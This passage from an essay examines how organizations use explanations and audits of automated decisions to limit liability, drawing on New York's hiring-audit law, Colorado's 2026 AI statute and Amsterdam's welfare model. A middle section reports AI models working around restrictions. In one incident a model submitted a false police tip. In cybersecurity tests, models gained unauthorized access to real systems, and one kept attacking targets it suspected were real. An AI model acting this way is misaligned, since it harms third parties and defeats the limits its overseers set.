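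In 1998 the Supreme Court made such procedures part of a formal defense in some harassment cases. An employer can avoid liability for a supervisor's harassment if it took reasonable care to prevent and correct it, and the employee unreasonably failed to use the employer's procedures. A benefits agency might want to argue similarly that its letters told the claimant why she lost her payments and how to appeal, and that she didn't appeal.

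The legal scholar Ari Waldman found the same pattern in privacy law. After interviewing privacy professionals and others at technology companies, he argued that companies often meet vague legal duties with policies, impact assessments and training records. The people who prepare these documents, some of them outside vendors, tend to see their job as reducing the company's legal risk.

Companies could end up meeting a duty to explain a model's output with a standard template. If a law requires "meaningful information" without defining it, one company can write a template, and once a regulator accepts it, others can copy it. Regulators don't always accept this, though. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned US lenders not to pick the closest reason on the bureau's own sample form if that wasn't why they had refused someone.

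### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools every year for race and gender bias. Employers must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. They don't have to explain why the tool gave anyone a particular score, so the law is evidence about disclosure in general rather than explanations in particular. But it is one of the few AI disclosure laws where researchers have counted who complied.

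For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than 5 percent of the employers had published an audit.

The rest may not have broken the law, since many may not use such tools and others may use one in a way the law doesn't cover. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override what people concluded from other information. Each employer decides for itself whether this describes its hiring and doesn't have to publish its reasoning. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

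An audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it recommends 50 percent of white applicants and 35 percent of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.35/0.50 = 0.7. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination, and nearly all the audits that employers published showed ratios above that. The tools may have been fair, but the published audits could be mostly favorable even if many tools were biased. An employer that got 0.7 could tell its recruiters to give the score a little less weight, conclude that the law no longer applied, and publish nothing.

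New York City was poorly equipped to detect violations of its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the state comptroller audited the city's enforcement and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that the city had missed, while the city had found one. A summary of the audit, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the city had particular trouble enforcing the law when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

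In New York, saying nothing seems to have protected employers quite well. Edelman, by contrast, described employers who produced a lot of paperwork to show that they were complying. An employer probably has little reason to produce even symbolic paperwork if nobody checks for it. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has agreed to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations, which may change employers' incentives.

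### What staff do with explanations

The most direct evidence that organizations use explanations to protect themselves would come from watching staff choose between two true explanations, or delete a sentence after a lawyer objected to it. Few studies have done anything like this. The closest well-known one is a 2020 paper by Umang Bhatt and colleagues, who interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organizations. Most of the explanations these organizations produced went to their own engineers, who used them to fix models, rather than to the people affected. The organizations therefore had explanations they didn't share, but some may have withheld them because they thought them unreliable.

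Lawsuits give some evidence of what companies say once they are accused. UnitedHealth stresses that physicians make its decisions, and Workday has kept its bias tests secret by treating them as legal advice. Lawyers took both positions in court, where defendants are expected to defend themselves, so these positions don't show how a company writes to the thousands of people who never sue. To learn that, a researcher would need drafts of the company's letters with the editors' comments.

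### A false tip about a murder

Companies also publish explanations without being sued. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model's task was to think up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic told the police about it 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

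Two days after that, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It described several actions Claude had taken on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police called the time taken to detect and report the tip "unacceptable".

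Suppose somebody could explain exactly how an instruction to perform an example task led the model to fill in a form about a murder. That explanation would help Anthropic train the next model, but it would not show why the company let a model act on random pages with working forms, or why the police heard nothing for 81 days. The model's behavior and the company's choices were both necessary for what happened, much as the software and the staffing were in the Tempe crash.

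One can read the episode as candor. Anthropic volunteered the information, acknowledged that its own tests had caused the problem, and cut off internet access even though it was useful. A company that wanted to use its model to avoid blame could have fixed the problem without mentioning a tip that had gone to spam.

The police can fairly read Anthropic's report another way. They learned of the tip two days before the report came out, so the timing suited the company better than them. Anthropic also judged for itself how serious the impact was, and the phrase "unintended model actions" makes it sound as if the model was the one that acted. If Anthropic's staff found the tip in early October, they reported it quickly, and the failure was in monitoring. If they found it in July, the report is much harder to call candid.

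In another set of incidents that summer, a company tested its own excuse. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that some of its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* adds that Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access. This explanation sounds complete, and it is convenient for Anthropic because the company sells the model.

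Anthropic's researchers then ran a counterfactual test, editing a transcript to give Claude Mythos 5 stronger hints that its targets were real. The model kept attacking them, although it acknowledged that real harm was now more likely. Anthropic published the transcript and called the models' actions misaligned, but said it thought such behavior was unlikely in ordinary use. The test made both the model and the company look worse, so an explanation of a model can undermine a company's defense, at least when the company is willing to run the test and publish the result.

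### Colorado replaces a duty of care with a duty to explain

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad AI law that never came into force. It would have required organizations to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by their models, run risk-management programs and carry out annual impact assessments. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, replaces that law and drops all three requirements (GLACIS, 2026). The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

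The new law relies much more on explanations. If a model materially influences a decision against someone in an area such as jobs, housing, credit or public benefits, the deployer must give that person a plain-language description of the decision and the model's part in it within 30 days. The deployer must also tell them how to find out which model and data it used, correct errors in the data, and ask for a human review. The reviewer must have the power to overturn the decision, and must look at primary evidence and not simply defer to the model.

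A review like this could restore the check that the benefits agency's managers abolished. But the agency has to offer it only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the claimant might not qualify for a review or an explanation. The law excludes activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention, though the sentence can also be read as excluding only controls that other laws require. If the exclusion covers all fraud prevention, the agency could avoid explaining her score because it is a fraud score. Health insurers covered by the federal health privacy law are also exempt from most of these duties, except in employment decisions.

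The law's liability rules apply to lawsuits under Colorado's existing discrimination laws. Courts must divide fault between developers and deployers in proportion to how much each was to blame. Suppose a landlord rejects an applicant based on a recommendation from a screening company's model, and a court finds unlawful discrimination and sets her damages at $50,000. If the screening company was 70 percent at fault, it owes $35,000 and the landlord owes $15,000. If the company has gone bankrupt, she may collect only the $15,000, because each defendant is liable for the whole amount only where existing law already makes them so.

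The law also voids certain indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's liability. Without this rule, a large developer could make its customers agree to pay for discrimination that was the developer's own fault.

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) gives a favorable reading of the law, as moving attention from the technology to its effects on people. Supporters can also point to two sentences in the law that seem to address Edelman's argument. Under them, neither using a model nor complying with this law excuses an organization for breaking another law. The 2024 law would have presumed that organizations that followed its requirements had taken reasonable care, so its impact assessments could have protected those organizations from liability as well as protecting people from harm.

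Critics can reply that the impact assessments might have found discrimination before it hurt anyone, whereas an explanation arrives afterward. A person who receives a useless explanation can't sue over it, because only the attorney general can enforce the duty to explain. Until 2030, if he thinks a violation can be fixed, he must usually give the organization 60 days to fix it before taking it to court, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. For the first fiscal year, half of which falls before the law takes effect, the legislature provided $46,190 and assumed the work would take 40% of one full-time employee's time. New York's experience suggests that these limits on enforcement are a serious weakness.

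A developer is liable only if the deployer used the model in a way the developer intended, documented, advertised or agreed to. The law requires developers to list known inappropriate uses, so a developer can limit its liability with a long list of warnings, even if it suspects that customers will ignore them. Because fault is divided between the developer and the deployer, each has a reason to offer the court whichever explanation shifts blame to the other.

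### What the Colorado letters would have to include

How much the explanations reveal will depend on the attorney general's rules. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), goes further than the law's wording. It would require a deployer to give the principal reasons for a decision, state any score it relied on, and describe what human reviewers did. A deployer that couldn't accurately explain the reasons would be breaking the law, even if the cause was the model's complexity.

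Assuming the law covers the benefits claimant, the draft would require a letter giving her score of 0.55 and the data behind it. If the agency described its process honestly, she would also learn that nobody had read her file. But the letter wouldn't have to mention that the threshold used to be 0.60. Under the draft, the deployer's "internal standards or policies" are not a specific enough reason for a decision, but the applicant's credit score and length of employment are. This sensibly rules out a vague excuse, but it also steers deployers toward citing facts about the applicant, even when a change in policy determined the outcome.

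One exception is a sample letter that tells an applicant her income was above a program's limit of $75,000, which at least identifies the organization's cutoff. The draft also allows deployers to add statistics, such as how many people received each result. The agency could disclose that it now stops payments to 80 of every 1,000 claimants instead of 8, but it wouldn't have to.

Another provision could produce the kind of paperwork that worried Edelman. The draft rules presume that a model influenced a decision when, for instance, it scored someone, the decision-maker saw the score, and the decision agreed with it. According to Seyfarth, a law firm, organizations might have to keep evidence that a person exercised independent judgment. A good record would show what else the caseworker read and why it mattered, rather than just a box she ticks on every file. To tell whether a record reflects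 independent judgment, a court would need to know how long she spent on each file.

The department published a revised draft on 6 October and heard opposing complaints at a hearing on 26 October. EPIC, a privacy group, testified that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that some requirements went beyond the law and were unworkable. The department had said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organizations adjusted, but the Chamber wanted something more binding, preferably a delay of at least a year. The department's assurance might be enough for an organization that plans to send bland template letters.

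xAI sued in April 2026 to challenge Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) notes that the case could delay the law that replaced it. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that enforcement was suspended, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still advised organizations on 20 November to prepare for 1 January. Nobody can know whether the letters will protect deployers until deployers have sent some and a court has considered one.

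### A city that tested its model and stopped

Amsterdam published embarrassing results about Smart Check, a model it developed from 2019 to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. This suggests that organizations do not always use explanations and audits only to protect themselves. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes what happened.

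Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Its designers chose a type of model that lets people see how each fact affects the score, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. In the first tests, it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city gave some past cases more weight and others less until Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were equally likely to be wrongly flagged.

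The city also consulted its data protection officer, an outside commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all of them approved. But a council of welfare recipients and advocates, which persuaded the city to drop some variables, still wanted the project stopped, partly because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, with caseworkers reviewing the same ones. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. The bias had also returned in a different form, with the model now wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. That November the official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

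Before the pilot, Amsterdam could have defended Smart Check in court with a bias test, a human rights assessment, expert approval and a readable model. These efforts were apparently sincere, but the model still failed, so even documentation compiled in good faith is weak evidence that a model treats people fairly. The city found the problem by comparing how often the model wrongly flagged real applicants from different groups, not by reading the model.

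Amsterdam's openness had limits. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* recounts that officials immediately handed over everything its reporters requested in 2023, but that they were confident at the time that the model was fair. Organizations with less confidence may not test their models at all. Rotterdam and France's social security agency both admitted they had never checked theirs for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Still, Amsterdam also released data from the pilot that went badly, which a purely defensive organization would have resisted.

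Groot Wassink was also protecting himself, in a way. He told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot showing "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticized him. He had a reason to stop the pilot because other people could see the results. Workday's lawyers, by contrast, can keep unfavorable test results from the people suing the company.

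Amsterdam has not corrected its public explanation of the Smart Check model. The city's entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms, *Researchworthiness*, lists the model as out of use. But the entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes the claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff do. The pilot had contradicted the second claim and cast serious doubt on the first. Someone who relied on the register could believe that the model was fair and effective, and might not understand why the city stopped using it.

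The city has gone back to having caseworkers decide whom to investigate. Its own tests had found that they, too, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on their biases but has postponed it several times.
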